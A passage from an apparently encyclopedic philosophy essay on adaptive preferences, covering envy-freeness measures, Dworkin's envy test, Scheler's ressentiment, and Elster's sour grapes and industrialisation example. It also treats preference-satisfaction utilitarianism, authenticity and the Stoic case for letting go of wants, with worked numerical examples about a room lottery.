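where *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) is what person *j*'s goods are worth to person *i*. Endriss and colleagues suggest taking only each person's largest gap and adding these up, or looking only at the most envious person. In the table, Anna starts with the same values for the rooms as in the earlier example. Boris and Carla have their first choices, so she is the only envious person in every row.

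| How Anna changes | Her values (attic, balcony, cellar) | People she envies | Sum of gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 10, 8, 2 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| grows fond of the cellar | 10, 8, 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| goes off the balcony | 10, 1, 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| goes off the balcony and longs for the attic | 20, 1, 2 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

When she grows fond of the cellar, most of her envy disappears but neither count changes. A researcher who looked only at the counts would miss this kind of gradual adaptation. In the last row, she envies fewer people than at the start, but more intensely.

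Intensity is hard to measure because it depends on the units. If all Anna's values doubled, every gap would double too, although she would make the same choices between rooms. Thomson describes another measure, based on how much the other person's basket would have to shrink before someone no longer preferred it to her own. If Anna would swap her groceries for anything more than half of Boris's, the factor is one half. This uses only her preferences between baskets, but it doesn't work for goods that can't be divided, such as an attic.

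Another measure in Thomson's survey also subtracts the amounts by which people prefer their own goods to other people's. Winners can therefore lower the total by valuing their own goods more. If Boris's value for his balcony rose from 10 to 13, the total would fall by 6, or 3 for each of the two people he compares himself with, but Anna would be no less envious. Thomson notes that none of these measures has axiomatic foundations, meaning that nobody had derived them from basic principles of fairness.

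### Dworkin's envy test

Thomson says that dividing indivisible goods without money to compensate the losers is a problem that almost by definition has no fair solution. Dividing the three rooms is such a problem, yet the envy disappeared just because the loser changed her mind.

Economists usually assume that people always want more of everything, which implies that anyone with less of everything than a neighbour must envy him. Under this assumption, someone can still learn to value a particular good less, as long as she would always like more of it. Suppose a brother has six sacks of rice and four chickens, and his sister has seven sacks and one chicken. If she thinks a chicken is worth two sacks, she values her share at 9 sacks and his at 14, so she envies him. If she has learned to think of meat as food for men, and thinks a chicken is worth only a quarter of a sack, she values her share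 at 7.25 sacks and his at 7. She no longer envies him, though she would still like another chicken.

This is a problem for the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who built a theory of equality on the absence of envy. The *Editors' Note* to an essay on Dworkin by the economist Hal Varian says that Dworkin relied heavily on the economists' idea of an envy-free allocation. Dworkin imagines people who arrive on a desert island and bid for everything on it, each with the same number of clamshells. Their shares are equal once nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition he calls the envy test. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) notes that this argument is unusual, since people more often see markets as a source of inequality.

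Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that Dworkin's envy test covers wealth, land, occupation and material goods. A charity worker doesn't envy a banker if she would refuse his salary when it came with his job. Passing the test is necessary for equality but not sufficient. People can't transfer disabilities or talents to one another, so Dworkin deals with disabilities and unequal talents separately, by asking what insurance people would have bought against them.

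Dworkin favours equalising resources instead of welfare partly because of expensive tastes. His character Louis has cultivated tastes that cost a lot to satisfy, and a government that equalised welfare would have to give him extra at everyone else's expense. Under the envy test he gets nothing extra, because he doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle. The sister, who has learned to have cheap tastes, gets nothing extra either.

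She would have done better under the auction than under the test alone. She would have had as many clamshells as her brother, however little she wanted, and could have spent the ones she had left on something else. But a government that applies the test to an existing division may find no envy among people who never had an equal amount to spend.

Another of Dworkin's characters, Jude, starts out content with little, then chooses to develop tastes as expensive as other people's. Clayton notes that if justice meant equal access to welfare, Jude should get fewer resources than others, because he could have stayed content with less. Dworkin uses the case to question whether it should matter that Jude chose his tastes. If it doesn't, a person who once adapted to having little is still entitled to an equal share when she starts wanting more.

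### Which preferences should the test use?

Using original preferences would work for Anna, who handed in a list before the lottery, but not for the sister if she has always had her current tastes. It would also hold people to wants they had good reason to give up, as the New York families did when they found out how unpleasant the journey to school was.

The test could instead require that people form their preferences under fair conditions. Dworkin's principle of authenticity is a requirement of this sort. *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton 2002) describes a related condition, under which a change in how someone wants to live is genuine only if it comes from reflecting on the merits of the alternatives. Anna wouldn't meet this condition if she stopped wanting the attic without ever seeing it, but she might if she had first spent a week in each room.

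Reflection may not be enough, however. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that adaptive preferences may be preferences that people form for the wrong kind of reason. If disliking the attic would make Anna feel better, she has a reason to want to dislike it, but that is not a fault in the attic. She could think about the rooms for weeks and still turn against the attic mainly because she expects relief from doing so.

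A third option is to accept the revised preferences. Dworkin thinks that people can claim something as a disadvantage only if they treat it as one in their own lives. Clayton (2000) supports this with the example of Michael, who loses his taste for football and acquires a more expensive one for cricket. His welfare falls, but he thinks the change has made his life better, so it would be odd to compensate him. It would be just as odd for a housing officer to tell Anna that she is deprived if she would turn down the attic.

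Dworkin makes an exception for tastes that people disown. He thinks someone has a handicap if she can't bear tap water, sees no good reason for this and wishes she could drink it. So the sister could complain if she regretted having learned not to care about meat, but not if she approves, and people who have adapted thoroughly probably do approve.

Clayton's 2002 article also questions whether respect for people's own values requires the state to accept their judgment of what they lack. Dworkin argues that a life goes well only if the person identifies with it. But a government could subsidise worthwhile activities and still let people choose whether to take them up. By the same reasoning, it could pay for the sister to go to school even if she felt she lacked nothing.

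Thomson also describes a test that ignores preferences and requires only that nobody have at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. Adaptation can't distort this test, but the test also can't account for real differences in what people want. If the sister had three sacks and one chicken and her brother had six sacks and four chickens, the division would fail whatever she had learned to want. If she had seven sacks instead of three, it would pass, even if she would love to have his share.

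### Resenting the owner

Anna may stop wanting the attic but still resent Carla. Thomson lists several changes that one could use to tell the two attitudes apart. In one, Anna gets an attic as good as Carla's, and Carla keeps hers. In another, Carla has to move to a cellar, and Anna stays where she is. If Anna only wants an attic, she will welcome the first change and gain nothing from the second. If she would be pleased to see Carla in a cellar, her satisfaction depends on what Carla has, which the economic definition of envy doesn't require.

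The German philosopher Max Scheler (1915), in *Ressentiment*, developed an idea of Nietzsche's into a theory of how envy makes people devalue things. The process begins when someone wants a good that another person has but can't get it. Her frustration becomes envy only when she starts to hate the owner, as if she lacks the good because the owner has it. The feeling may pass if she can earn the good, steal it or at least shout at the owner. If she feels powerless and has to hide her envy, it can turn into ressentiment, a lasting rancour that she keeps reliving. She relieves the tension by belittling the owner's qualities, and may eventually reject the values by which the owner seemed better off.

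Scheler gives the example of ageing. An old man who resigns himself to the loss of his youth can still value youth and not begrudge it to the young. If he can't resign himself, he may decide that youth was never worth much. Resignation changes what he hopes for but not what he values, so it avoids the mistake of the fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Scheler thinks the devaluation is never complete, because people dimly sense the real value behind the false one. This makes it hard to classify them by their choices. He also thinks people with ressentiment come to enjoy finding fault and don't seriously want anyone to meet their demands. If Anna were like this, she might refuse a free chance at the attic even though part of her still wanted it.

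Scheler would not expect ressentiment in a room lottery, though, because he says that only envy of what another person is, or of inborn qualities such as beauty, leads people to devalue what they envy. He also expects more ressentiment where people have equal rights but very unequal wealth, power and education, because they feel entitled to compare themselves with everyone. He relies on anecdotes and on sweeping, often insulting generalisations about women, Jews and disabled people, so his theory is better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. *On ressentiment, Resentment, and Some of Their Uses* (La Vergata, 2026) traces how the idea has since spread through philosophy, psychology, sociology and politics.

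### Devaluing the good or its owner

Fussi (2019) argues in *Envy and its Objects* that sour grapes can serve two purposes. She imagines a woman whose friend Mary buys a beautiful house in Tuscany. Missing out on the house hurts, and would hurt just as much if a stranger had bought it, so the woman may decide that the garden is too small. She may also criticize the house to make Mary's success look smaller, perhaps by asking whether Mary will ever be able to go on holiday again. Fussi finds this second motive in a great-aunt in Proust, who persuades herself that other people's advantages are drawbacks so that she can pity them.

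If the woman really changes her mind about the house, economic envy falls whether her motive is simple longing or envy of Mary. Her reaction would distinguish the two motives if Mary lost the house to a fire. She would gain nothing if she had simply longed for it, but would feel some relief if she was envious. And if Mary replaced it with a villa by the sea, the envious woman would probably find something wrong with the villa too.

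People can also devalue the owner instead of the good. If Anna decides that Carla is a snob, she still ranks the attic first and envies Carla as much as ever in the economic sense. Fussi cites research by the psychologist Susan Fiske in which groups that felt inferior acknowledged that more successful groups were competent but saw them as cold, and saw themselves as less competent but warmer.

Philosophers disagree about whether envy has to be hostile. Some, including Robert Roberts and Sara Protasi, distinguish malicious envy from a benign kind that leads people to improve themselves. Justin D'Arms replies that an envious person is unhappy about being worse off than a rival, and that either catching up or dragging the rival down would solve the problem. A decent person may refuse to do harm because of her morals, but this doesn't make her envy a separate kind. Fussi agrees and thinks most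 supposed cases of benign envy are really admiration. For example, children who practise harder because of Lionel Messi don't see themselves as his rivals.

Much of this dispute is about which feelings count as envy. But both Protasi and Fussi think it matters whether people believe they can still get what they lack. People with some hope have a reason to try to catch up, while those without it are more likely to become hostile. In Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's study, hope also affected how much people valued a lost freedom. So the conditions that lead people to stop wanting something may also be those in which they resent whoever has it.

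Scheler and Fussi use examples to argue that envy and devaluation are linked, but they don't measure envy before and after people devalue something. A researcher could measure it by having people compete for a prize, then asking the losers how much they want it and how they feel about the winner, both right away and some weeks later. If people devalue things to ease envy, the losers whose desire for the prize falls most should also lose the most resentment. People should also devalue the prize more when a rival wins it than when nobody does. The volunteers in the handgrip experiment had no rivals, so if they did come to think less of the snacks they missed, envy was not the reason.

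## Whether people are better off for having revised their wants

Elster argues in *Sour grapes* that the fox's preferences can hardly justify keeping him from the grapes, since he stopped wanting them because he expected to be kept out. Yet if satisfied wants are all that matters, a farmer who fences off the vine does him no harm.

In his preface to *Sour grapes*, Holton distinguishes two parts of the objection to the theory that we should satisfy people's wants. First, if wants could adapt without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did, so the theory would give no guidance. Second, any guidance it does give may be bad.

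### Was industrialisation worth it?

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, which he discusses in his essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He compares village life before industrialisation, industrial life as it turned out, and a fairer industrial society in which more people benefit or everyone benefits more. He uses letters instead of numbers, so the numbers in the table are invented to meet his conditions. The table shows total satisfaction in each society, judged first by people's wants before industrialisation and then by their wants afterwards.

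| Whose wants | Village life | Industrial life as it was | Fairer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| before industrialisation | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| after industrialisation | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The villagers have what they like best, so their satisfaction is 10. Once industry arrives, people would hate to go back, but they now want a fairer society, which they can't have. This frustration leaves their satisfaction at 8.

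A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't say whether industrialisation was a good thing, because each generation ranks its own world above the other's. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must recommend the village, where satisfaction is 10, over industrial society, where it is 8. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks industrialisation freed people from wants they had adapted to the limits of village life, and that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. If only satisfaction mattered, he says, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old rural life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

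Elster accepts that the pursuit of material goods eventually becomes an addiction, but he doubts that it had become one in the early stages of industrialisation. He doesn't claim that frustration is good in itself, or that people should pursue material goods forever.

Brian Barry, who reviewed Elster's book in the London Review of Books in 1983, thought the comparison between lives in 1750 and 1850 was badly defined. Hardly anyone was alive in both years. A woman of 1850 might say that she would find the life of a man of 1750 hard, but that it would probably have been all right if she had grown up as him. Barry thought it would make more sense to ask her whether the man was happier than she is, but her answer would no longer be a preference between two lives.

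He also asks how Elster counts satisfaction. Suppose a villager has five wants, all satisfied, and a mill worker has twenty, of which twelve are satisfied. The mill worker has eight more frustrated wants than the villager, but also seven more satisfied ones. If the number of satisfied wants is what matters, industrialisation may be better even without any appeal to autonomy.

Mongin (1991) doubts that anyone could fill in the whole table. The 6 and the 7 require villagers to evaluate a society that doesn't exist yet, and the 12 requires factory workers to evaluate one that never existed. A conventional utilitarian needs only the 10 and the 8, which describe how satisfied people are with lives they have led.

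Mongin also finds that Elster's two tests of autonomy conflict in this example. Factory workers want something beyond their reach, which Elster treats as a sign that their wants haven't simply adapted. But they have also reversed the villagers' strict preference for village life, and Elster's other test rules out such reversals, which is why Anna failed it when she came to prefer the cellar to the attic. Elster expected few changes of preference to pass that test, because people rarely plan their characters. The case that the workers are more autonomous therefore depends on their unmet wants, which are weak evidence because envy of a neighbour or a shopkeeper's flattery can also produce them.

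Elster admits another gap in his argument, which is that factory workers may have been frustrated because they wrongly expected to get rich. Drawing on earlier writers, he suggests that people see no chance of advancement when it is rare, but think it almost certain once it becomes fairly common. A utilitarian could refuse to count disappointment that comes from irrational hopes. If the workers would have scored 11 with realistic expectations, adding up satisfaction would favour industrialisation after all. Elster tentatively replies that even a modest, correctly estimated chance of getting ahead may make people acutely dissatisfied, and that a moral theory shouldn't depend on such facts.

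### Which wants should count?

The same numbers give different verdicts depending on whose wants one uses.

| Standard | Village or industrial life? | Industrial life as it was, or fairer? |
|---|---|---|
| original wants | village (10 to 6) | fairer (7 to 6) |
| revised wants | industrial (8 to 3) | fairer (12 to 8) |
| both, and they must agree | no verdict | fairer |
| each society by its own people's wants | village (10 to 8) | unknown |
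| neither, but health, income or autonomy | depends on the facts and their weights | fairer, if it improves them |

As with the students' room lists, people's original wants may rest on ignorance, and almost any outcome can look good when judged by their revised wants. Elster himself would let wants people acquire by learning replace their earlier ones.

Requiring both sets of wants to agree avoids choosing between them, and it still favours the fairer society here. But it gives no answer whenever people have reversed their preferences, which is when one is most needed. One entry is marked "unknown" because the 12 is only what factory workers expect from a fairer society. People who lived in one might develop new wants and be no more satisfied than the factory workers were.

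Von Weizsäcker tries to save judgements based on individual preferences by looking at steps instead of end points. He counts a change as an improvement if people can get there through a series of steps, each of which they want at the time. If villagers would have welcomed a better loom, then a small workshop, then a factory with decent wages, industrialisation could count as an improvement even if satisfaction had fallen from 10 to 8, because his general theory never compares satisfaction across different tastes.

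Whether this works depends on how people's tastes change. Elster retells an early example of von Weizsäcker's in which someone obsessed with novelty has some bread and some wine, and accepts any exchange that gives him more of whichever he has less of.

| | Bread | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| after one exchange | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| after two | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| after three | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Someone who always wants more of whatever he has least of can welcome every exchange in a series, even though every two exchanges halve everything he has. Von Weizsäcker's later theorem rules out this decline for people whose tastes lean towards what they already have. But Elster notes that a very conservative person might refuse the same exchanges in reverse, because each would reduce whatever she has most of. She would be stuck at a quarter of a loaf, even though two exchanges would double everything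 she has.

Von Weizsäcker sees the same danger in politics, where he expects democratic majorities to vote for the status quo. He thinks markets escape stagnation more easily because an entrepreneur can introduce something most people would have rejected. If people come to like it, he takes that as a sign that it was an improvement. He also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of one market at a time remains valid if and only if preferences are adaptive in his sense.

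But later approval by itself is weak evidence that people are better off. People who prefer whatever they have will tend to approve of a new product once they are used to it, and they would also have approved of the old one if nothing had changed. This is why it matters so much to his theory that people want each step at the time.

### Removing a want

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can make a person's wants match the world by changing either the world or the wants. If satisfied wants are all that matters, it makes no difference which one changes. For example, one could feed a starving man who wants food, or one could try to make him want to die.

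As an extreme case, Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and gives people the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they passionately want it to be even. Everyone connected to the machine is as satisfied as possible, so a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences should connect everybody.

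One might object that people strongly prefer not to have anyone tamper with their preferences. Zinke replies that the machine could change that preference first, and then nobody would object to the rest. The reply is disturbing, but it is hard to fault if satisfaction is all that counts.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that creating an extra preference and satisfying it does no good, because only frustrated preferences matter. On this view, called antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is as good as no preference. Half of what the machine does would therefore be pointless, since nobody gains from acquiring a wish about fish. But deleting people's frustrated wants still seems as good as satisfying them, and the villager with five satisfied wants is better off than the mill worker with eight frustrated ones.

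Fehige's view therefore avoids one odd result but keeps the one that troubled Elster. On this view, the fox is equally well off whether he gets the grapes or stops wanting them, even though he eats only if he gets them. Someone who thinks these outcomes differ in value must explain the difference by something other than frustration, such as pleasure, health or the fox's control over his own life.

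Zinke considers a rule that gives priority to people's actual preferences and allows changing them only when they cannot be satisfied. The rule would let a parent steer a daughter with a terrible voice away from her dream of pop stardom, and it would keep everyone out of the machine. But Zinke cannot find a way to justify it by appealing only to the satisfaction of preferences. The obvious reasons for it are instead that people's preferences belong to them and that people should direct their own lives.

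### Wants that people didn't choose

Those reasons concern autonomy, and Elster's complaint is that the fox never decided to stop wanting grapes. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn makes the link to welfare explicit. He calls preferences "authentic" if satisfying them makes a person's life go better, and proposes that these are the preferences without a covert explanation, meaning one the person is necessarily unaware of. On his account, if Anna's taste for the cellar depends on her not knowing where it came from, satisfying it does not make her life go better.

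In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011), the American philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influences. Bruckner thinks an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, whatever its cause.

Hugh Breakey defends a version of this test in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) and illustrates it with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game, and being stopped from playing would be a real loss. So a bad origin doesn't always make a preference worthless.

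But Amy, unlike the fox, is free to do otherwise. She can give up tennis whenever she likes, and by Elster's own standard a want that persists under such freedom isn't adaptive. A closer parallel would be a woman who loved tennis in a village with no other pastime. Elster's odd but sensible suggestion for such cases is to look at what else she wants. If she also longs for a piano and a swimming pool, she doesn't generally limit her wants to what the village offers, so her love of tennis is more likely to be her own.

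In practice, Colburn's and Bruckner's tests may often give the same result. If Anna could learn that she warmed to the cellar because she couldn't have the attic, and still like it, the explanation wasn't covert in Colburn's sense, and she would probably endorse the preference too. The tests give different results when someone would lose a preference if she understood its cause, but would approve of it after any examination that didn't reveal that cause.

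Whether a person's new wants survive examination depends largely on what counts as examining them. If a moment's thought is enough, the wants of someone who has thoroughly adapted will pass, because she will judge them by her new values. Hardly anyone's wants will pass if the person must know everything about the alternatives. Breakey wants the reflection to be informed. He uses an example from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in which men flatter girls from the age of fourteen and the girls come to place their hopes in adorning themselves. They may not know what other kinds of happiness are open to them, or how quickly this kind passes, and Breakey thinks they wouldn't endorse the preference if they did.

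Others reject the charge of irrationality altogether. Barry thinks most people tend to come to like what they can get and lose their taste for what they can't, and he asks what is supposed to be wrong with that. Every want has causes, as Elster accepts, so an unplanned adjustment might be just luck. Barry would call the fox irrational only if it deluded itself about the grapes. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Sandven also holds that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational.

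Even if the critics are right about autonomy, saying that Anna is worse off is a further step. Elster treats autonomy and welfare as separate values, so on his view she may have gained welfare and lost autonomy. Colburn does take the further step, because on his account a preference counts towards a good life only if it has no covert explanation.

### Goods that people stop missing

Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that people lose things that are good for them even if they don't want them. This objection draws on the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. Sen's doubts about the Singur widows' answers are one example.

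In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams note that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would lead her to want it. They also consider a compromise, on which a thing is valuable only if somebody wants it, but its value doesn't depend on how strongly they want it. The awkward result is that freedom could remain extremely valuable to someone while her desire for it faded almost to nothing, then become worthless once the desire was gone.

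Breakey replies that many of the capability theorists' examples don't involve a change of preference. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. He separates five changes that people tend to lump together, and Anna could undergo each of them as follows.

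| Breakey's category | Anna's version | Does she still want the attic? |
|---|---|---|
| moral disapproval | she thinks it greedy to want the attic | yes |
| resignation | she thinks that what she wants makes no difference or doesn't matter | yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | wanting the attic made her unhappy, so she stopped | no |
| sour grapes | she decides that nobody would like the attic | no |
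| emotional smearing | she dwells on its faults, but would take it if it came free | yes, underneath |

Vasanti is resigned to abuse but still wishes to be free of it, so a utilitarian can count that wish without relying on a list of objective goods. The utilitarian can also tell her that she is wrong to think her wishes don't matter.

This is a good reply about Vasanti, but it doesn't cover people whose wants have really changed, such as the sister in the earlier example who learned to care little about meat. For them, Breakey separates what a preference can justify from what it can't. A woman living under illiberal laws may reasonably decide that she doesn't want a career, and others should respect that in their dealings with her. If she concludes that careers are bad for women in general, including her daughters, she has made the fox's mistake. Her preference made sense because of her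 circumstances, so it gives a government no reason to offer other women fewer opportunities.

Khader's definition of adaptive preferences relies on an objective idea of basic flourishing, but she warns against treating people who adapt to deprivation as if they couldn't think for themselves, since they may be making a sensible bargain among bad options. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a related objection about disability. If a disabled woman says she wouldn't want a cure, dismissing her preference as adaptive assumes that her disability is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. Lucas found that people's satisfaction fell after they became disabled, but this doesn't settle the matter, because losing an ability one has relied on is different from never having had it.

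Breakey thinks adaptation can help identify objective goods. Nussbaum herself accepts that people are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly, but people seem unable to adapt to having no control over their lives and sink into helplessness. This suggests that some control is a need, unlike flying. However, this method would miss harms that persist after people get used to them, as when a child stops noticing hunger but still doesn't grow.

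### Giving up too soon

People who stop wanting something also stop trying to get it, even though it may later become easier to get. Suppose Anna can apply for the attic every January, and by her original values it is worth 8 points more to her than the cellar. Suppose also that the effort of applying takes away half a point, and the frustration of spending a year wanting a room she doesn't have takes away another point (both figures are invented). If her chance is 10%, she can expect to gain 0.8 and lose 1.5, so she does better to forget about the attic. If the university then converts another floor and her chance rises to 50%, trying would be worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, but she won't apply because she has stopped checking the noticeboard.

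Elster's remarks about advancement suggest that this could happen on a large scale. If people treat a small chance as no chance, they adapt to a situation worse than the one they are in. Breakey can reply that he defends only accurate adaptation, and that the Stoics didn't advise anyone to give up ambitions that merely require a lot of work. He also argues that governments have a reason to keep laws stable and follow them, because people can adjust sensibly only if they know what to expect. He cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wanted the law to protect people's expectations because disappointment hurts more than never having hoped.

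Whether Anna loses anything by missing the notice depends on whether we judge by her original wants or her revised ones. The 2.5 points are based on her original values. If she now truly prefers the cellar, the extra attics are of no use to her, and someone judging by her revised wants would say she was right not to look.

People may also misjudge how much they would enjoy success, as Sjåstad's participants did after hearing that they had done badly on a test. Suppose Anna thinks the attic would be worth only 4 points more than the cellar when it would really be worth 8. She will apply if her chance is above 1.5/4, or 37.5%, though applying is worthwhile above 1.5/8, or about 19%. Her mistake harms her only when her chance is poor but not hopeless, between these two figures. If it is lower, she is right to give up, and if it is higher, she applies anyway.

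### The case for letting go

Breakey calls the adjustment he defends Hellenistic because the Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece both started from the idea that happiness depends on having wants one can fulfil. He gives four reasons why hopeless wants make people unhappy. Such wants end in disappointment, and until then they cause fear and stress because the person can't control the result. Some are unpleasant simply to have, like an itch. Pursuing hopeless wants also takes time and energy that the person needs for other aims.

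Another argument, contrary to Elster's complaint, is that revising one's wants can make a person freer. Epictetus says that anyone who can give or withhold what a person wants is that person's master. If Anna's happiness depends on getting the attic, the housing officer has this power over her, and she can remove it by learning to want something else. If she measures success by how well she lives and studies, which is closer to the Stoics' own advice, her success won't depend on any lottery.

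Elster thinks that deliberately revising one's wants, which he calls character planning, can raise welfare without reducing autonomy, and that it usually does more good than sour grapes. Anna has the cellar, which she originally values at 2, but wants the attic, which she values at 10. Her frustration would end if she came to value the attic at only 2 or the cellar at 10, but the first change would leave her with a room worth 2 to her and the second with a room worth 10. Mongin notes that ordinary utility theory can't easily express this difference because it has no absolute zero from which to measure. Elster also advises against removing every unmet want, because he thinks happiness requires some frustration. Someone who revises their wants deliberately can keep some frustration, while an unconscious process tends to eliminate it.

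Elster and the philosopher Luc Bovens both distinguish deliberate from unconscious adaptation, and Zinke mentions this distinction as a possible way to decide which changes are acceptable. Breakey thinks most real cases lie in between. People burn photographs of a former lover, tell themselves to grow up, or force themselves to leave the house. They know roughly what they are doing and why, even though they aren't following a Stoic training programme. If this kind of adaptation counts as autonomous, Elster's objection applies to fewer people than he supposed.

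Psychologists study a similar process called goal disengagement, which means withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal. In 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues reported that people who said they found it easy to let go of unattainable goals tended to have higher wellbeing, as did people who said they readily took up new ones. These are correlations between self-reports, and the influence could run the other way, since letting go is presumably easier when the rest of life is going well. People can also give up a goal without thinking any less of it. A runner with a ruined knee may take up coaching and still believe that nothing compares with running. The findings therefore support giving up unattainable goals more than they support coming to think less of them.

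Revising a want can also be the only way for everyone to get what they want. Zinke describes a couple planning a honeymoon. One wants the sea, the other wants the mountains, they can't afford both, and they want to go together. No trip can satisfy them both unless one of them comes to like the other's idea. Few people would call this a troubling loss of autonomy, perhaps because neither of them imposed the limit on the other.

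### Limits that someone could move

Some of the disagreement is about what welfare is, so more facts about Anna wouldn't resolve it. Suppose she is cheerful in the cellar, would turn down the attic, and has a cough from the damp. If welfare is feeling happy, she is doing well. If it is having what one wants, she is doing as well as Carla. If it includes health regardless of what one wants, the cough means she is doing less well than Carla. Someone who holds this last view can still advise her to make the best of the cellar while she has to live there, because her cheerfulness doesn't make the cough worse.

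Whether a student should learn to be content with a poor room depends partly on whether she has to live there. Defenders of adjustment usually have in mind limits that nobody can change, such as a lost voice, a dead friend or the inability to fly, while critics usually think of limits that would change if enough people demanded it. Both can be right about their own examples. But people who are adjusting often can't tell which kind of limit they face, and adjusting may affect whether the limit can be changed. One student who stops asking for a better room makes no difference to the university, but if all the students stop asking for better rooms, it is unlikely to build any.

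The source of the limit also matters. Anna might be in the cellar because a storm destroyed the attic, because she came last in a fair lottery, or because the university reserves the good rooms for men. She could make the same adjustment in each case and end up equally content. Her contentment helps someone who has wronged her only in the last case, because the university can cite it as evidence that the rule does no harm. Under Breakey's distinction, she can accept the cellar for herself without approving of the rule for anybody else, including the women who apply next year and will still want the attic.
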